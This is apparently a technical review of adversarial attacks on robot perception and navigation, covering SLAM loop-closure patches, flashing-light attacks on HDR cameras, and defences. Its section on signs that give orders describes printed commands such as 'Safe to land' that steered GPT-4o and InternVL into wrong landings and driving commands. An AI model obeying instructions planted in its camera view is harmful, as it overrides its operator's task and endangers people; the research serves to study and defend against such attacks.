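An error in a robot's map may last longer than a wrong distance, which can disappear as soon as the stripes leave the frame. Many robots use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which they build a map while tracking their own position on it. Small tracking errors add up, so the software looks for loop closures, where the current view resembles a place already on the map. When it finds one, it treats the two places as the same and adjusts the whole map to fit.

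An attacker can cause a false loop closure by making two places look alike. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, includes an experiment on ORB-SLAM2, a widely used SLAM program. The researchers added patches and objects to make a T-junction resemble a stretch of straight road elsewhere on the map. The program found 34 matching points between the two views, enough to accept the match. When the vehicle reached the junction, the program located it on the straight road. A robot with this position error could easily miss its turn, though the experiment measured only the error itself.

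A simple calculation shows how one false match can distort places the patch never touched. Suppose a robot drives 40 metres down a straight corridor and records its position every 10 metres. At the far end, a patch convinces it that it is back at the start. The software looks for the positions $x_0,\dots,x_4$ that best fit all the evidence, which in the simplest version means minimising

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}(x_{i+1}-x_i-10)^2+(x_4-x_0)^2.$$

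The best compromise makes each 10-metre leg 2 metres long on the map, so the corridor shrinks from 40 metres to 8. Every doorway along it is mapped in the wrong place, and covering the patch won't correct their positions.

Real systems have safeguards against this. According to *AEROS* (2021), some check each proposed loop closure before accepting it, while others give less weight to matches that conflict with the rest of the map. In the corridor, the false match conflicts with all four measured legs, so a program with strict checks would probably reject it. However, *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (2018) explains that places that look alike tend to produce many false matches that are consistent with each other. These are harder to reject than a single false match, and recovering from a wrong choice is difficult.

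There is limited evidence that such errors go on to disrupt a robot's route, though the mechanism makes it plausible. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) describes earlier work in which a highly textured patch caused false loop closures in ORB-SLAM. It says that the distorted map led to "catastrophic localization and navigation failures", but gives no success rates or path lengths. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) altered pixels in recorded image sequences and measured the error in the estimated path, but recordings can't show what the robot would have done next.

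In a direct test, a robot would build its map with the patch in place, then make several trips after the patch was removed. Comparing those trips with trips on a clean map would show how long the damage lasts and whether the robot repairs the map as it drives. The closest result so far comes from Xie and colleagues' experiment on altered objects. A wrong label on the map sent the agent to the wrong part of the building, but the experiment used stored images.

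### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras have a high-dynamic-range (HDR) mode that takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them, so that bright and dark areas both show detail. This works well only if the light stays roughly constant between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used a flashing lamp to vary the light. Longer exposures usually catch more of the flashes than shorter ones, so the exposures are inconsistent, and the merged image can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but doesn't have to touch it.

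Indoor tests on seven cameras compared the attack with steady light and with flashes at random rates. The results varied widely between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames taken during the attack were at least 80 percent darker than under steady light, and about a quarter were that much darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of the frames were that much darker in both comparisons. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter images during the attack.

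The Wyze figures are less dramatic than they seem, because the scene was already dark without the lamp. The median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under the steady lamp and 9.0 under attack. A frame matching the unlit scene would be 84 percent darker than one under the steady lamp, so it would count as an extreme failure. The attack seems to have kept the lamp's light out of the image without darkening the unlit scene much. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten attacks and in none of the runs with steady or random light. Domeke and colleagues don't report how often it did so with no lamp.

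A camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30 percent of frames, so merged exposures can't be the only cause of the damage. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres at night, and daytime images changed by less than about 8 percent even at close range.

The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. The lamp stood 3 metres in front of the camera. The screen showed a green path when the view was clear, and a red, blocked path when a sign, cone or pedestrian was in view and the lamp was off. It showed neither when the lamp was flashing. The area around the cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames, but the areas around the pedestrian and the sign became brighter.

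This test lacked the steady-light control, so ordinary glare from a lamp at close range could also have made the path disappear. Domeke and colleagues measured a damaged image and a change on the display, and they state that they haven't established a failure of detection, planning or vehicle control.

### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can influence a robot that uses one without relying on fine image detail. Burbano and colleagues placed signs with written commands in view of the robot's camera. These signs count as an appearance attack because they are visible and don't block the robot's path, but they work through the meaning of their words.

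The attack is black-box, although the attacker knows the instructions the robot's operator gave the model. A second language model proposes short commands, and the researchers try each one on several images. They then search for the combination of words and colours that most often produces the answer they want. They tested two models, GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5, on three tasks. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, the driving agent DriveLM had to choose a command, and the tracking program CloudTrack had to identify a police car from the air.

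Press accounts such as MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma* give success rates of 68.1 percent for landing, 81.8 percent for driving and 95.5 percent for tracking. The paper reports, in the same order, 72.8, 81.8 and 92.0 percent for GPT-4o on the images the researchers used to design the signs. The 95.5 percent figure appears only in the paper's introduction, and the 68.1 percent figure may come from another version.

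Results on new images are a better guide, since an attacker wouldn't know exactly what the camera would capture. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows come from still images with the sign added by software, and the last two come from photographs that a small robot vehicle took of printed signs.

| Test | Outcome scored | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
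|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, new images | Choice of roof | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Driving, new images | Driving command | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Tracking, new images | Choice of car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robot vehicle, sign on another vehicle | Driving command | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot vehicle, sign to the side | Driving command | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more accurate than InternVL when there was no sign, but it was also much easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability.

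In the robot tests, a second vehicle stood in front of the first, so the right command was to stop. Burbano and colleagues define success as making the robot drive forward and collide. However, they describe the evaluation as taking photographs in different positions and lighting and checking the model's command, and they do not report a collision count. These rows therefore measure wrong commands given in response to images from a real camera.

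Only the drone simulation tested where a journey ended. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on the roof strewn with debris, the drone wrongly went there in 92 percent of runs. The test covered one pair of roofs and replayed the same flight path each time, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

The study partly separates the effect of the words from that of the colours, a control that most studies of appearance attacks lack. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3 percent of the time, phrases from the researchers' list in plain colours succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, and the full search succeeded 72.8 percent of the time. In the tracking task, writing the name of a police department on the wrong car in plain lettering was nearly enough by itself, succeeding 86.5 percent of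 the time.

Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional patch with no readable text, using white-box access to a third model, LLaVA. In the landing task, a patch covering 5.5 percent of the image raised the attack's success rate from 0 to 10 percent, and one covering 64 percent raised it to 40 percent. They added these patches by software, so camera effects cannot explain the weak result. They suggest that a small patch has little influence on a model that processes the whole scene and reasons in steps.

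GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the obstacle. In one robot test, its output warned of a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward, but still gave the command to proceed, citing the sign as evidence that this was safe. GPT-4o identified the objects correctly but chose the wrong action, as Apollo and Autoware did when they stopped for boxes beside the lane. The signs changed both a local decision, whether to proceed, and a global one, which roof to choose.

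### What production vehicles do differently

MotorBox says the study doesn't show that cars now on sale are vulnerable, because those cars use specialised vision systems instead of general-purpose language models. It adds that production cars in Europe still require a driver to supervise them. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that the signs aren't necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet, but warns that carmakers are starting to rely more on models of this kind. Both models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

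Some older attacks covered stop signs or altered lane lines, including one in which small stickers on the road misled Tesla's Autopilot. Ismail argues that these attacks have limited effect in practice because a car that misses a stop sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake. This is a good reason to expect fewer crashes than missed signs, but the car must detect the other traffic in time. The argument hardly applies to altered lane lines, where the danger is that the car steers out of its lane.

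How long the error lasts also matters. *RACF* (2026) tested patch attacks on a small model car. Half-second attacks made the detector lose its target for 7 or 8 frames and succeeded half the time. One-second attacks succeeded 90 percent of the time, and three-second attacks always succeeded. A patch that works only for a moment as a car passes may therefore have little effect.

Other sensors would help most against false distances. Lidar and radar don't depend on matching stripes or merging exposures, so they could show that an obstacle detected by a stereo camera isn't there. A robot with only cameras can't make this check. Domeke and colleagues caution that a vehicle still needs its cameras for lane markings, traffic lights and the content of signs, and that its software may keep using a damaged image if nothing marks it as faulty.

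More sensors would help less against a written command. GPT-4o had already detected another vehicle in the way, and a lidar reading would have given it the same information. The robot would need a separate program that could block forward motion regardless of the language model's output.

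## Whether a defence against one attack helps against the other

Defence experiments can help explain why an attack works. If training on noisy images protects an agent from noise but it still gets stuck behind an added box, the two attacks probably exploit different weaknesses. If the same training helps against both, they may share a cause, such as a policy that fails whenever a scene differs from those it was trained on. Either conclusion requires a comparison with an agent given the same amount of extra training without the noise, since extra training alone could make an agent more reliable.

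### Training on false images

Adversarial training shows a network altered inputs during training so that it learns to respond to them correctly. Early attempts with Atari agents used weak attacks and brought limited improvement, as Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*. Later methods estimate the worst possible alteration instead of trying a few. SA-DDQN, which Zhang and colleagues developed from their state-adversarial model, trains a network that gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a score $Q(s,a)$. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

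$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the preferred action in the true state, $B(s)$ is the set of allowed false states and $c$ is a safety margin. The difference in brackets is positive if a false image makes some other action look better. Training reduces the penalty until the preferred action scores at least $c$ higher than any other action under every allowed false image.

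No one can test every perturbed image, so RADIAL, another method, calculates upper and lower bounds on the score of each action. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. If "forward" must score between 5.1 and 5.9 and "left" between 4.0 and 4.8, no allowed perturbation can make the network prefer "left" in that frame. This guarantee is called a certificate. If the range for "left" reached 5.3, the two ranges would overlap and the calculation would be inconclusive, because the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones.

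A certificate covers one frame at a time, and only frames where the ranges don't overlap. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, reports perturbations smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range that changed the preferred action of SA-DDQN agents, although the defence was meant to withstand perturbations up to that size. A valid certificate would rule this out, so those frames presumably had none. The study doesn't report how often the attack succeeded.

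### Sensitivity that moves elsewhere

Korkmaz also found that the smallest perturbations that worked against adversarially trained Atari agents were smoother and broader, with less fine detail, than those that worked against ordinary agents.

A second test blacked out one pixel at a time and measured how much worse the agent's choice became. In the game Freeway, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to the part of the screen where it plays, while the adversarially trained agent's sensitive pixels formed a grid. In Pong, Korkmaz's measure of spread implies that the ordinary agent's sensitivity was equivalent to about 2,500 equally important pixels, compared with about 4 for the adversarially trained agent. Korkmaz concludes that the training removed some sensitivities and created others.

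Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared two adversarial training methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL, with ordinary training under changes that could occur naturally, such as different brightness, blur, a slight rotation or a shift of a pixel or two. The results table covers two games. Every change except blur reduced every agent's score by at least 88 percent, so those results can't show which training was better. Adversarial training did better under blur. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent lost 98 percent of its score when the image was blurred, while the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.3 percent.

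Korkmaz had chosen those settings for their effect on ordinary agents. The evidence against adversarial training was clearer when Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Across a wide range of small brightness increases, the adversarially trained agent's play collapsed while the ordinary agent's hardly changed.

Korkmaz calls all these changes imperceptible, based on LPIPS, the image-similarity score that AdvNav also used. This is plausible for a shift of one pixel. But one setting multiplies every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which a person would almost certainly notice, since on a scale from 0 to 255 it would turn everything below 115 black.

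Neither study tested navigation, but a robot encounters changes in brightness whenever someone opens a blind. Training an agent only against pixel noise might therefore give it no protection against an attacker who controls the lights, and might even make it more vulnerable. Camera lenses preserve broad, smooth patterns better than fine grain, so adversarial training could push attackers towards patterns that are easier to use in the physical world.

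### Cleaning the image first

Input purification leaves the policy alone and tries to remove the perturbation before it reaches the network. One approach trains a denoiser to reconstruct the original input. Another makes the input coarser, so that the true and false versions become identical. Luu and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose output can't change too sharply with their input. If the same transformation $T$ is in place during training and use, then

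$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\ \le\ \zeta\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big\|T(s)-T(\hat s)\big\|.$$

The left side is the largest loss of value the attack can cause, and $\zeta$ is a constant. If $T$ maps each state and all its false versions to the same point, the loss is zero.

Coarsening sensor readings rarely removes a small perturbation from all of them. Suppose a robot rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1 and an attacker can move a reading by 0.005. Rounding removes the change for about 90 percent of readings. The other 10 percent are so close to a rounding boundary that the attacker can push them across it, which changes the rounded value by 0.1, twenty times the original change.

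Luu and colleagues report that vector quantisation, which replaces an input with the nearest entry in a learned set, protected agents from several attacks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agents received short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of camera images.

Neither this bound nor a certificate covers an added obstacle. The observation is still accurate with the obstacle present, so $\hat s$ equals $s$ and the bound gives a loss of zero, however long the detour. The bound compares two runs in the same world, so it does not measure the effect of adding an obstacle to that world. The grid agent that moved back and forth forever behind a three-cell wall could have had a certificate for every step.

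A denoiser might make an obstacle more dangerous. If the denoiser was trained only on images of empty corridors, it could treat an unfamiliar box as noise and replace it with empty floor.

### Painting over a patch

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defended a robot arm against patches in simulated tasks. The arm used OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. RECLAIM uses the network's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, to find a region that may contain a patch. It doesn't retrain the network.

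The gripper also attracts the network's attention, so RECLAIM first discounts the places where the arm should appear, given its joint angles. It then tries edits on each suspicious region, such as greying it, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that reduce the network's attention to the region and the uncertainty in its choice of next movement. It normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 steps before comparing edits again.

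The table shows success rates in percent for all four task groups combined and for two of the groups separately. The shuffled patch contains the same pixels as the original in random order.

| Image | All tasks, no defence | All tasks, RECLAIM | Object tasks, no defence | Object tasks, RECLAIM | Long tasks, no defence | Long tasks, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8 | 67.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
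| Grey patch | 67.9 | 59.2 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.6 | 61.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Designed patch | 0 | 52.9 | 0 | 70.0 | 0 | 38.3 |

The grey and shuffled patches serve as a control, which most studies of attacks on navigation lack. They did almost no harm without the defence, so the failures came from the design of the attack patch rather than its presence.

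RECLAIM also lowered overall success by nearly 9 points with the grey patch, and most of the loss was in the long tasks. Without a patch, success fell from 50 to 30 percent, but this fall is less certain because it represents a drop from only 10 to 6 successes out of 20. The defence's benefit also depends on the network. With a second network, NORA, RECLAIM raised success under attack only from 37.1 to 40.1 percent.

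Zhu and colleagues kept each patch at a fixed position in the image, which is the easiest case for an edit that lasts 20 steps. An indoor agent that moves 25 centimetres per step can travel 5 metres in that time, and by then a patch on the wall may have grown, shifted or left the frame. Each full comparison of edits also took 5.9 seconds on average, so a robot driving at 1 metre per second would have to stop and wait or travel nearly 6 metres without an updated action.

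The arm's known geometry has no obvious equivalent in navigation. A robot searching for a chair can't work out in advance where the chair will appear, so the defence might paint over the chair or a real box in the robot's path. If noise covered the whole frame, the defence would have no particular region to edit. Judging an edit by the policy's response could still work in navigation, perhaps first for marks on the lens, which stay in one place. Other patch defences would need similar adaptation, since Wang and colleagues note that several were not designed for embodied systems.

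### Retraining on one blocked map

In their 2018 study of baffles on grid maps, Chen and colleagues also tested a defence. They retrained the agent on a map with one baffle, chosen at random from those that had defeated it, then tested it on the other successful baffles for the same original map. The retrained agent coped with 93.02 to 98.64 percent of them, depending on map size.

The paper's text gives 93.89 percent as the lowest rate, but its results table lists 93.02 percent for maps of 70 by 70 cells. The table is probably right, because the reported attack rate implies 129 successful baffles on a single map of that size, and 120 out of 129 is 93.02 percent. The figures for three other sizes match in the same way. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the results come from one map per size instead of the 1,000 described.

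Conventional adversarial training, which uses many altered maps, protected the agent slightly better than the single-baffle method (96.54 percent overall compared with 95.50) but took much longer. On the smallest maps it took 984 seconds, compared with 256 for the single-baffle method. On maps of 100 by 100 cells it took 32,259 seconds (about nine hours), compared with 1,456 (about 24 minutes).

Such a large benefit from one example suggests that the agent didn't have to learn each obstacle separately. It may have learned to go round walls in general, or it may only have learned a route that avoids the strip of the map where all the baffles lay. Chen and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by designing new baffles against the retrained agent, but they tested only those designed against the original one. They also don't report how the retrained agent did on the unaltered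 map, or how an agent with the same extra training but no baffle would have done.

The study includes one small cross-test. Gradient regularisation, a defence developed against small input perturbations, penalises a network whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. It achieved a protection rate of 83.67 percent against the baffles. This suggests that the two attacks may partly exploit the same weakness, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how they applied the method or whether that agent also trained on blocked maps. If it did, practice with the baffles could account for the protection, so a proper cross-test is still needed.

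### Practising with broken routes

PROPER, a training method from Lin and colleagues, prepares agents to deal with blocked routes when following verbal directions. It simulates the blockages by deleting links. Training starts with open routes, and the method blocks a route only once the agent has begun to follow it correctly. It also teaches the network to distinguish the best route in an open building from the best detour in a blocked one.

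The table shows success rates in percent for three agents in buildings they hadn't trained in.

| Agent | Open route | Blocked route, ordinary training | Blocked route, PROPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDropout | 45.9 | 23.9 | 30.3 |
| RelGraph | 52.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| VLN-BERT | 61.5 | 38.8 | 42.9 |

Each agent lost at least 22 points when a single link was removed, even though its images were unaltered. Some of the added difficulty is unavoidable, since the average reference route grew from 9.5 to 15.9 metres. PROPER recovered between a sixth and a third of the loss. Successful trips became less direct, with SPL divided by the success rate falling from 0.93 to 0.85 for EnvDropout. The retrained agents may have explored more, or may have completed some harder trips that the others failed.

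PROPER could plausibly help against some image perturbations too. An agent that takes a wrong turn because of a brief perturbation is in much the same position as one forced off its route by an obstacle. Lin and colleagues found that PROPER also improved success on open routes, by 1 to 3 points in unseen buildings, which they attribute to better recovery from the agent's own mistakes. Under a universal perturbation, the agent would still receive perturbed images after leaving the route, so learning to recover would probably help much less.

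### Replanning and recovering from a stop

A modular robot can replan its route around a real obstacle if it detects the obstacle and another route exists. But replanning can make matters worse when a corrupted image causes the robot to detect an obstacle that isn't there, because the planner avoids it as it would a real one. This may explain why Chattopadhyay and colleagues' map-building agent took long detours when its lens was dirty.

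The robot could check each obstacle up close before accepting a detour, but this costs time when the obstacle is real. In the building with corridors of 10 and 14 steps, suppose the robot is at the junction and its camera shows a block 6 steps into the short corridor. If the block is false, going to look saves 4 steps. If it is real, the robot walks 26 steps instead of 14 and wastes 12. When $q$ is the probability that the image is false, checking pays on average only if

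$$4q>12(1-q),\quad\text{or}\quad q>0.75.$$

A second look from the junction would be cheaper. It would expose a momentary error, but not a pattern that stays on every frame.

Cautious planners need rules for ending a stop as well as for starting one. For example, the software could remove a parked bicycle from the queue at a stop sign once the bicycle has stayed still long enough. For the two boxes beside a 2.7-metre lane, Wan and colleagues suggest a smaller safety margin at low speed. Reducing the margin from 0.4 to 0.2 metres would leave a calculated width of 2.3 metres, enough for Apollo's 2.11-metre-wide car to drive through slowly.

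That margin also protects the car from errors in perception. With 0.2 metres instead of 0.4, the planner can tolerate only half the error in each box's estimated position. If a striped pattern or a scratched lens shifted that estimate, the rule that freed the car from a needless stop could make it scrape the box. A recovery rule therefore needs testing with false images too, even though it is meant for real obstacles.

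### Why a second sensor helps against only one attack

If a stereo camera detects a surface 2 metres ahead and a lidar measures 20 metres of free space in the same direction, at least one reading must be wrong, which is a reason to distrust the camera. An image perturbation changes only the camera data, so the attacker would have to hide the contradiction by falsifying the lidar data to match.

If a real box is 2 metres ahead, both sensors correctly report 2 metres, so comparing them gives the robot no reason to ignore the box. A second sensor wouldn't have helped Apollo with the two boxes beside the lane either, because its planner already had the boxes' exact positions.

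Detecting a contradiction between sensors doesn't show which one is right. Lidar can miss a pane of glass, so a cautious robot might always act on the nearer reading. It would then stop for the false obstacle, and the attack would still succeed. To drive on safely, the robot needs further evidence, such as a view from another angle or a known fault in the camera.

The check also requires two measurements of the same quantity, and an end-to-end policy may never produce a distance to compare with the lidar's. If a texture makes the network label a chair as a table, a distance reading can't correct the label. The comparison is therefore most useful when a misleading image creates or hides a surface, and less useful when it changes which object or route the agent chooses.

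### A test of both attacks on one agent

None of these defence studies tests the same defended agent against both image perturbations and physical obstacles. A joint experiment could train four versions of one agent for the same number of steps: one on perturbed images, one on blocked routes, one on both and one on neither. Each would then attempt the same journeys in the same simulated buildings under the following conditions.

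| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clean images, no obstacle | Normal performance and the cost of each defence |
| Random noise | The effect of unfamiliar images |
| Designed perturbation of the same size | The added effect of the design |
| Box in a random place | The effect of ordinary obstruction |
| Box in a chosen place | The added effect of the position |
| Visible box that the agent can pass through | The effect of the box's appearance |
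| Invisible box that blocks the way | The effect of blocking alone |

The last two conditions are possible only in a simulator, but they separate the box's effect on what the agent sees from its effect on where the agent can move. A real box always has both effects. If training on perturbed images helped with the box that the agent could pass through but not with the invisible one, it would have protected perception without teaching the agent to find another route. If it helped with the invisible box, that would suggest a more general benefit, such as better recovery from unexpected events.

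There is no natural scale for comparing the strength of a box with that of a perturbation. The experimenter could choose a box and a perturbation that each lower the undefended agent's success rate by the same amount, for example from 90 to 50 percent. The attacker should then redesign the perturbation and choose a new box position for each defended agent. Otherwise a defence could appear to work when it has only changed which perturbations or box positions make the agent fail, as may have happened with the retrained grid agents.

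Wrong steps, wrong routes and collisions should be scored separately. A step is wrong if it doesn't lie on a shortest path to the goal from the agent's current position. A route is wrong if it passes through different junctions or doorways from the best route. In the building with two corridors and no block, an agent that takes the long corridor has chosen the wrong route but makes only two wrong steps, because after those, turning back is no shorter than going on. An agent that weaves down the short corridor may make twenty wrong steps on the right route. When there is a box, the scorer should add it to the map only once it comes into view, so that the agent isn't penalised for what it couldn't know.

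Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points near a success rate of 50 percent takes roughly 400 journeys per group, if the groups are independent. Testing four agents under seven conditions would then take 11,200 journeys. Reusing the same journeys across conditions could reduce that number, because the experimenter could compare each agent's results on the same journey.
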